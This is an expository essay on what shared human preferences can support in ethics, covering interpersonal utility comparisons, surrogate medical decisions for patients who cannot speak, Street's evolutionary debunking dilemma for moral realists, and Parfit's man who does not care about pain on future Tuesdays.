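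| A partner's chastity | Men value it more than women | The sex difference appears in 23 of 37 samples | Country | Low |

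## What shared preferences can support in ethics

People differ a good deal in patience, caution and ideas of a fair share, but nearly everyone dislikes pain they have not chosen, and most people want to stay alive. Ethical arguments often rely on assumptions about these shared preferences, and evolutionary history supports some of those assumptions much better than others. A charity choosing between two villages assumes it can compare what its money would do for the people in each. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious stranger assumes the stranger would agree to it. Someone who argues that survival must be good because everyone wants it assumes that a shared preference is evidence of value.

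### Comparing one person's gain with another's

If you cannot use your ticket to a Mozart concert and want to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, you have to compare your friends' enjoyment, though you cannot observe it directly. The economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives this example in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* and points out that people make such comparisons all the time.

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins denied that anyone could scientifically compare one person's satisfaction with another's. An economist can observe that a woman prefers a concert to a film, and can find out how much she would pay for it, but Robbins argued that no observation shows whether her satisfaction is greater than someone else's. He did not object to people making such comparisons, but he thought they were value judgements. In 1938 he retold a story about an official in India who tried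 to explain to a high-caste Brahmin that everyone's happiness should count equally. The Brahmin replied that this could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins disagreed with the Brahmin but knew of no scientific way to prove him wrong.

Choices can measure how much one person wants different things. Suppose Priya would be equally happy with a film ticket or a gamble with a 50% chance of a concert ticket and a 50% chance of staying at home. If home scores 0 for her and the concert 10, the film scores 5. Joe is equally happy with the film or an 80% chance of the concert, so if home and the concert also score 0 and 10 for him, the film scores 8. There is one ticket for each event.

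| | Priya at the concert, Joe at the film | Joe at the concert, Priya at the film |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as measured | 10 + 8 = 18 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Joe's scores tripled | 10 + 24 = 34 | 5 + 30 = 35 |

Tripling all of Joe's scores changes none of his choices, so his choices can't show which row is right. Priya should have the concert ticket unless one of Joe's points is worth more than 2.5 of hers. Some economists propose scoring each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. This produces an answer, but only by assuming that the difference between best and worst matters equally to Joe and Priya, which is what we wanted to find out.

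The tickets require a comparison of gains, and so does utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being. Other theories require a comparison of how well off people are to begin with. One is John Rawls's principle that a society should favour its worst-off members, although Rawls later measured this by goods such as income instead of by satisfaction. Harsanyi notes that one kind of comparison might be possible without the other.

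In 1955 Harsanyi argued, against Robbins, that if two people are alike in everything we can observe, we have no grounds for supposing that one of them feels more than the other. He held that people's preferences differ because of their genes, education and experience, but that the same psychological laws apply to everyone, so people with the same biology and history would have the same preferences. He writes a person's utility as V(A, R), where A is the person's position, R lists the characteristics that make their tastes differ from other people's, and the function V is the same for everyone. To estimate how much Joe would enjoy the concert, Priya should ask how much she would enjoy it with Joe's genes, upbringing and memories, much as R. M. Hare's version of the Golden Rule requires.

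V is the same for everyone partly because Harsanyi puts every difference between people into R. This makes his postulate hard to deny, but we cannot use it to compare two people until we know how each item in R affects the strength of their feelings. Harsanyi admits that we know very little about these effects and expects significant errors, especially about people from other cultures. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that nobody can fully take on another person's identity. He suggests ranking other people's possible lives out of sympathy for them, without imagining that we are them.

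### What common descent adds to the comparison

Common descent seems to provide some of the information needed to compare the strength of different people's desires. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, reconstructs the argument by comparing minds with livers. All human livers work in much the same way, because people inherit them from common ancestors and selection removed versions that worked badly. If the same is true of whatever makes people want things, one person's strong desire should be about as strong as another's. The philosopher Alvin Goldman similarly wrote in 1995 that selection may have made people "hyper-similar".

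Schulz does not think the argument succeeds as it stands. The leaves of sugar maples are much alike, but one may be three inches across and another six. If people's scales varied as much as these leaves, Priya would still get the concert ticket, because a factor of two is less than 2.5, but that much variation could change the result in a closer case. Also, selection makes a population uniform only if one design works best. If several work equally well, chance and local history may lead to different designs in different places.

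Scales of desire face a serious difficulty because selection acts on what animals do. If Joe's ancestors had felt everything three times as strongly as Priya's but made the same choices, they would have left just as many descendants. Selection can explain why nearly everyone would rather have a bruise than a broken leg, but not why the difference should be equally large for everyone. Inheritance gives a better reason to expect equal differences, since similar genes build similar nerves and brains. Schulz cites an estimate that people differ in about 0.1% of their DNA, but that is about three million letters, so it does not rule out some people feeling things more strongly than others.

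Brain research might eventually help compare people's well-being. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, argue that utility is neural activity that drives choices, not just a way of describing them. If so, researchers could in principle measure it, and similar brains probably have similar limits on it. But Robson and Robalino also argue that utility adapts to circumstances. Someone used to hardship may respond to a small improvement as strongly as a rich person responds to a large one, so equal brain activity would not show that the two were equally well off.

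Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends such comparisons using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. One could count how many of these steps separate an evening at home from the concert for each friend. This works only if a step matters equally to everyone, because someone who notices finer differences would count more steps without obviously gaining more.

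### A scale that people learn

The economist Ken Binmore thinks people get their common scale from their society. His *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) begins with Jeremy Bentham's remark that adding up people's happiness is like adding apples to pears. Binmore distinguishes sympathetic preferences, such as a mother's concern for her child, from empathetic preferences, which compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another, such as preferring to be Joe at the film rather than Priya at home.

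In *Natural Justice*, Binmore argues that empathetic preferences evolved because people needed them to agree on fair shares. Hunters who share meat insure one another against bad luck. To settle on a bargain, each has to imagine both catching something and catching nothing, and decide how much weight to give each position. Binmore thinks people inherit the ability to do this but learn the weights from their society, much as they inherit the ability to speak but learn a particular language. Members of one society can therefore agree about who needs the meat more.

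On Binmore's account, people can share a scale for comparing their gains even if there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger. The scale may also reflect who has power. A caste society might teach everyone to give a Brahmin's gains ten times the weight of anyone else's. The theory could explain why people accepted that scale without showing that anything was wrong with it.

Schulz agrees that culture probably affects the scale. Some traditions teach that pain is unavoidable and others that people should expect a life without it, which may change what people count as neutral. These lessons can spread because they come in the same stories as useful advice about farming or treating neighbours well. Schulz concludes that comparisons between people may sometimes be possible, and on his account should be most reliable among those who grew up with similar stories. He concedes that culture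 may teach people only how to express their feelings, in which case a loud mourner may not be sadder than a quiet one.

Comparisons between people are easiest to defend when the difference is large. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a strong painkiller, a patient with a crushed hand and a patient with a mild headache. The second patient should get it only if they feel everything many times more strongly than the first, which common descent makes unlikely. Harsanyi also trusts comparisons of ordinary pleasures and calamities, but doubts that he could tell how much other people enjoy esoteric abstract art. The Brahmin's claim looks weak too, because most human genetic variation lies within groups, so there is no biological reason to expect one caste to be ten times as capable of happiness as another.

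### Deciding for someone who cannot speak

When patients are unconscious or too confused to decide, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler published a meta-analysis of 16 studies of how well this works. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and the people who would decide for them guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the guesses were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person for the role or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

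Relatives misjudge what treatment patients want partly because they rely on their own wishes. Angela Fagerlin and her colleagues found in 2001 that relatives' guesses were closer to what the relatives wanted for themselves than to what the patients wanted. Relying on one's own wishes works well when nearly everyone wants the same thing. If a share p of people want a treatment, one person's wish matches a random stranger's with probability p² + (1 − p)².

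| Share of people who want the treatment | Chance of being right by assuming a stranger shares one's own wish | Chance of being right by assuming a stranger wants what most people want |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% |

Assuming that others share one's wishes is therefore fairly safe for pain relief after an operation, but not for a feeding tube in advanced dementia, where people disagree. It is also never better than going by what most people want. This is part of the case for a patient preference predictor, a statistical tool that Wendler and others have proposed for estimating a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp and his colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and past decisions. Critics object that a forecast based on other people leaves out the patient's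 own reasons, and that what someone wrote in good health may not show what they would want when ill. Many supporters want the forecast to help relatives, not replace them.

A default can be justified even when nobody knows much about the patient. Suppose an ambulance crew finds a stranger unconscious after a road accident. They could make the mistake of saving someone who would rather have died, or of letting someone die who wanted to live. If the second mistake is nine times as bad as the first, they should treat whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the patient would want it, since 1 ÷ (1 + 9) is 0.1. The actual chance is surely much higher. Treating is also easier to reverse than letting the patient die, because a patient who wakes up can refuse further treatment.

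The default weakens as doctors learn more. After some months they may be confident that a patient will never regain consciousness. Many people say they would not want to be kept alive in that state, and the patient has much less to lose by dying than the casualty on the road. The wish to live depends so much on what a life still offers that its evolutionary history is little help here, and the family has to ask what this patient would have wanted.

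Good evidence about the patient's own wishes should override the default, which is only a guess about those wishes. The clearest evidence is a refusal by a patient who understands the choice. An advance directive, in which someone states beforehand which treatments they would refuse, can serve the same purpose. So can a known conviction, even one that few people share, such as a Jehovah's Witness's objection to blood transfusions. A relative's report of what the patient said or did should count for more than the relative's opinion about what anyone would want.

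Evidence of a person's wishes can still be hard to interpret. In 2017, doctors in Miami described an unconscious man of 70 with "Do Not Resuscitate" and what appeared to be his signature tattooed on his chest. They first gave him treatment they could later stop. Ethics consultants advised them to respect the tattoo, and the doctors then found an official order that confirmed it. An earlier report described a man with a similar tattoo who did want to be resuscitated and had got the tattoo after losing a poker bet.

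Newborns have never had considered wishes, so doctors have to rely more on what newborns have in common with everyone else. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. In a small trial that Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues published in 1987, premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had smaller stress reactions and fewer complications. The dislike of pain, unlike a wish about dementia care, does not depend on a person's plans or convictions. Doctors can therefore have a very strong default of relieving a baby's pain, and the main reason to depart from it is the risk of the drug.

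### Street's dilemma for realists

The surgeon and the ambulance crew only need to know what the patient wants, but someone who argues that survival is valuable because everyone wants it also needs to know that people's wants are a guide to value. Street thinks that evolutionary history makes this especially hard to defend for realists, who hold that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If selection strongly influenced what people value, realists have to say whether selection was related to these truths. She argues that either answer creates a serious problem for their view.

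If realists say that natural selection had nothing to do with truths about value, Street argues, then it pushed people towards whatever values led to more descendants, whether or not those values were true. People's values might match the truth by luck, but most would probably be mistaken. A realist might reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. But Street says they can test a value only against their other values. If selection distorted all of these, reflection would rely on the same distorted values it was meant to correct.

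The obvious way for realists to connect selection with truths about value is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths. Derek Parfit suggested that humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for their speed. Street compares this with a simpler hypothesis, that people who valued their children looked after them and so left more descendants, whether or not it was true that children matter. An animal that fails to recognise a fire might be burned, but it is much less clear how an animal that looked after its young would be harmed by failing to recognise that it ought to.

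The simpler hypothesis also explains values that many people now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. That tendency would have directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A realist who thinks the tendency is mistaken can't say that it evolved because people recognised a truth.

Some realists identify facts about value with ordinary natural facts. For example, what is good for people may just be what keeps them healthy, and selection could certainly have favoured noticing what keeps people healthy. Street replies that the realist still has to know that goodness is health and not something else, and that selection has influenced people's judgements about that as well.

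Street concludes that value depends on people's attitudes, so it is no coincidence that selection led people to value what is valuable for them. She imagines that if humans had evolved more like the social insects, they might have cared about their own survival only as far as it helped the community. On her view, they would not have been overlooking the value of their own lives.

### Replies to Street

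Skarsaune considers what follows if pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Selection made people enjoy food, company and their children's welfare, and people came to value these things because they enjoyed them. If enjoying them is good, people are largely right to value them, even though selection never favoured true beliefs about value as such. David Enoch makes a similar argument that starts from the assumption that survival is good.

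If pleasure is not usually good, or pain not usually bad, then people are wrong about a great many things, such as whether it is better to have root-canal surgery with an anaesthetic. Realism would imply that many of their beliefs about value are false, but Skarsaune thinks this is no objection to realism, because in that case the beliefs are false.

Skarsaune's argument covers only values that come from pleasure and pain. Returning favours, admiring altruists and favouring one's own group seem to have other origins. He thinks selection has less influence on people's beliefs about these, since Christian ethics rejects repaying harm with harm, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject favouring their own group. He admits that this part of his argument is less conclusive. Street could also ask why realists are entitled to assume that pleasure is good,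 if selection would have led people to think so whether or not it is. Skarsaune shows that realists can explain why people are right about value if that assumption is true, but he gives no independent reason to accept it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer would make an exception for the principle that everyone's good matters equally, which they think people reach by reason. Their 2014 book compares this principle with complex mathematics, which people can also grasp although it was no use to their ancestors. Davies objects that reason may show only that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's. That would also be true if nobody's good mattered at all from the point of view of the universe.

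### What an evolutionary origin shows about a preference

Selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, so the fact that a preference evolved does not justify it. On Street's account, people's care for their families and their bias against outsiders both spread partly because they directed help towards relatives, but few people would conclude that the bias is as admirable as the care.

An evolutionary origin doesn't discredit a preference either. Human eyesight also evolved, but that is no reason to distrust it, because it helped our ancestors by showing them predators that were really there. To debunk a belief by pointing to its evolutionary origin, one has to show that holding it would have been just as useful if it were false.

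Many preferences, such as a liking for sugar, are not beliefs. They are neither true nor false, so they cannot be debunked. The judgement that sugar is healthy can be false, but evidence about teeth and diabetes tests it much better than evidence about how the sweet receptor evolved. If Joe enjoys concerts, going to one is good for him in at least that way, wherever his taste came from.

People may also have reached some moral beliefs by thinking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If they believe in equal human dignity because they recognised that humans have it, an explanation that mentions only brains and natural selection is incomplete. Street and the realists disagree about whether anyone can recognise such truths, so neither side can assume its own answer when explaining where the belief came from.

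### The man who does not care about future Tuesdays

In 1984 Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt just as much as on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational in itself, even if the man had made no factual mistake.

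Street's 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, defended a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In one version of her case, which Davies retells, the man needs a tooth out. The dentist can do it on Tuesday without an anaesthetic or on Wednesday with one, and the man books Tuesday if Wednesday is even slightly less convenient. When Tuesday comes he minds the pain like anyone else, so he cancels, and he may make the same mistake the following week. Meanwhile he has toothache on all the days he does care about. Davies therefore thinks that even someone who believes all reasons depend on a person's own wants can advise him not to book Tuesday.

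In Street's other version, a man called Indy is still indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes, because on Tuesdays he feels detached from it and does not suffer from it in the ordinary way. His choices then seem much less crazy. Street concludes that a person whose values are strange but fully coherent need not be making any mistake. She takes the same view of Allan Gibbard's imaginary Caligula, who coherently wants other people to suffer as much as possible, though she stresses that he would have to be very unlike a real human being.

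Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, replies that Indy is not the man we usually imagine as indifferent to future Tuesdays. Indy may want to avoid suffering, as most people do, but just not suffer on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon, unable to tell the date, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain.

Chappell therefore offers Indy a different choice. Indy can have moderate suffering on a Wednesday, or intense suffering on a Tuesday that he mistakes for a Wednesday, so that his detachment does not protect him. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts much worse suffering because of the name of the day, and seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

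This is a good reply to the claim that Indy's indifference is reasonable, but it does not show that the indifference is inconsistent. Someone who ignores all suffering on Tuesdays can still rank every option without a cycle that a trader could exploit. To call Indy irrational, one has to add that suffering matters whatever day it falls on. Selection could have led people to believe this whether or not it was true, as Davies argued about the belief that pain is bad. Street can therefore agree that Indy seems irrational to almost everyone and still deny that he is making a mistake.

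Consistency limits how a person's preferences fit together, but it does not determine what the person wants. Evolutionary history explains much better than consistency why dentists do not meet patients like Parfit's, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. If a dentist did meet such a man, and knew that he would mind the pain when Tuesday came, the dentist would have good reason to insist on an anaesthetic. The reason would be the man's own dislike of the pain on the day, regardless of how many other people shared it.
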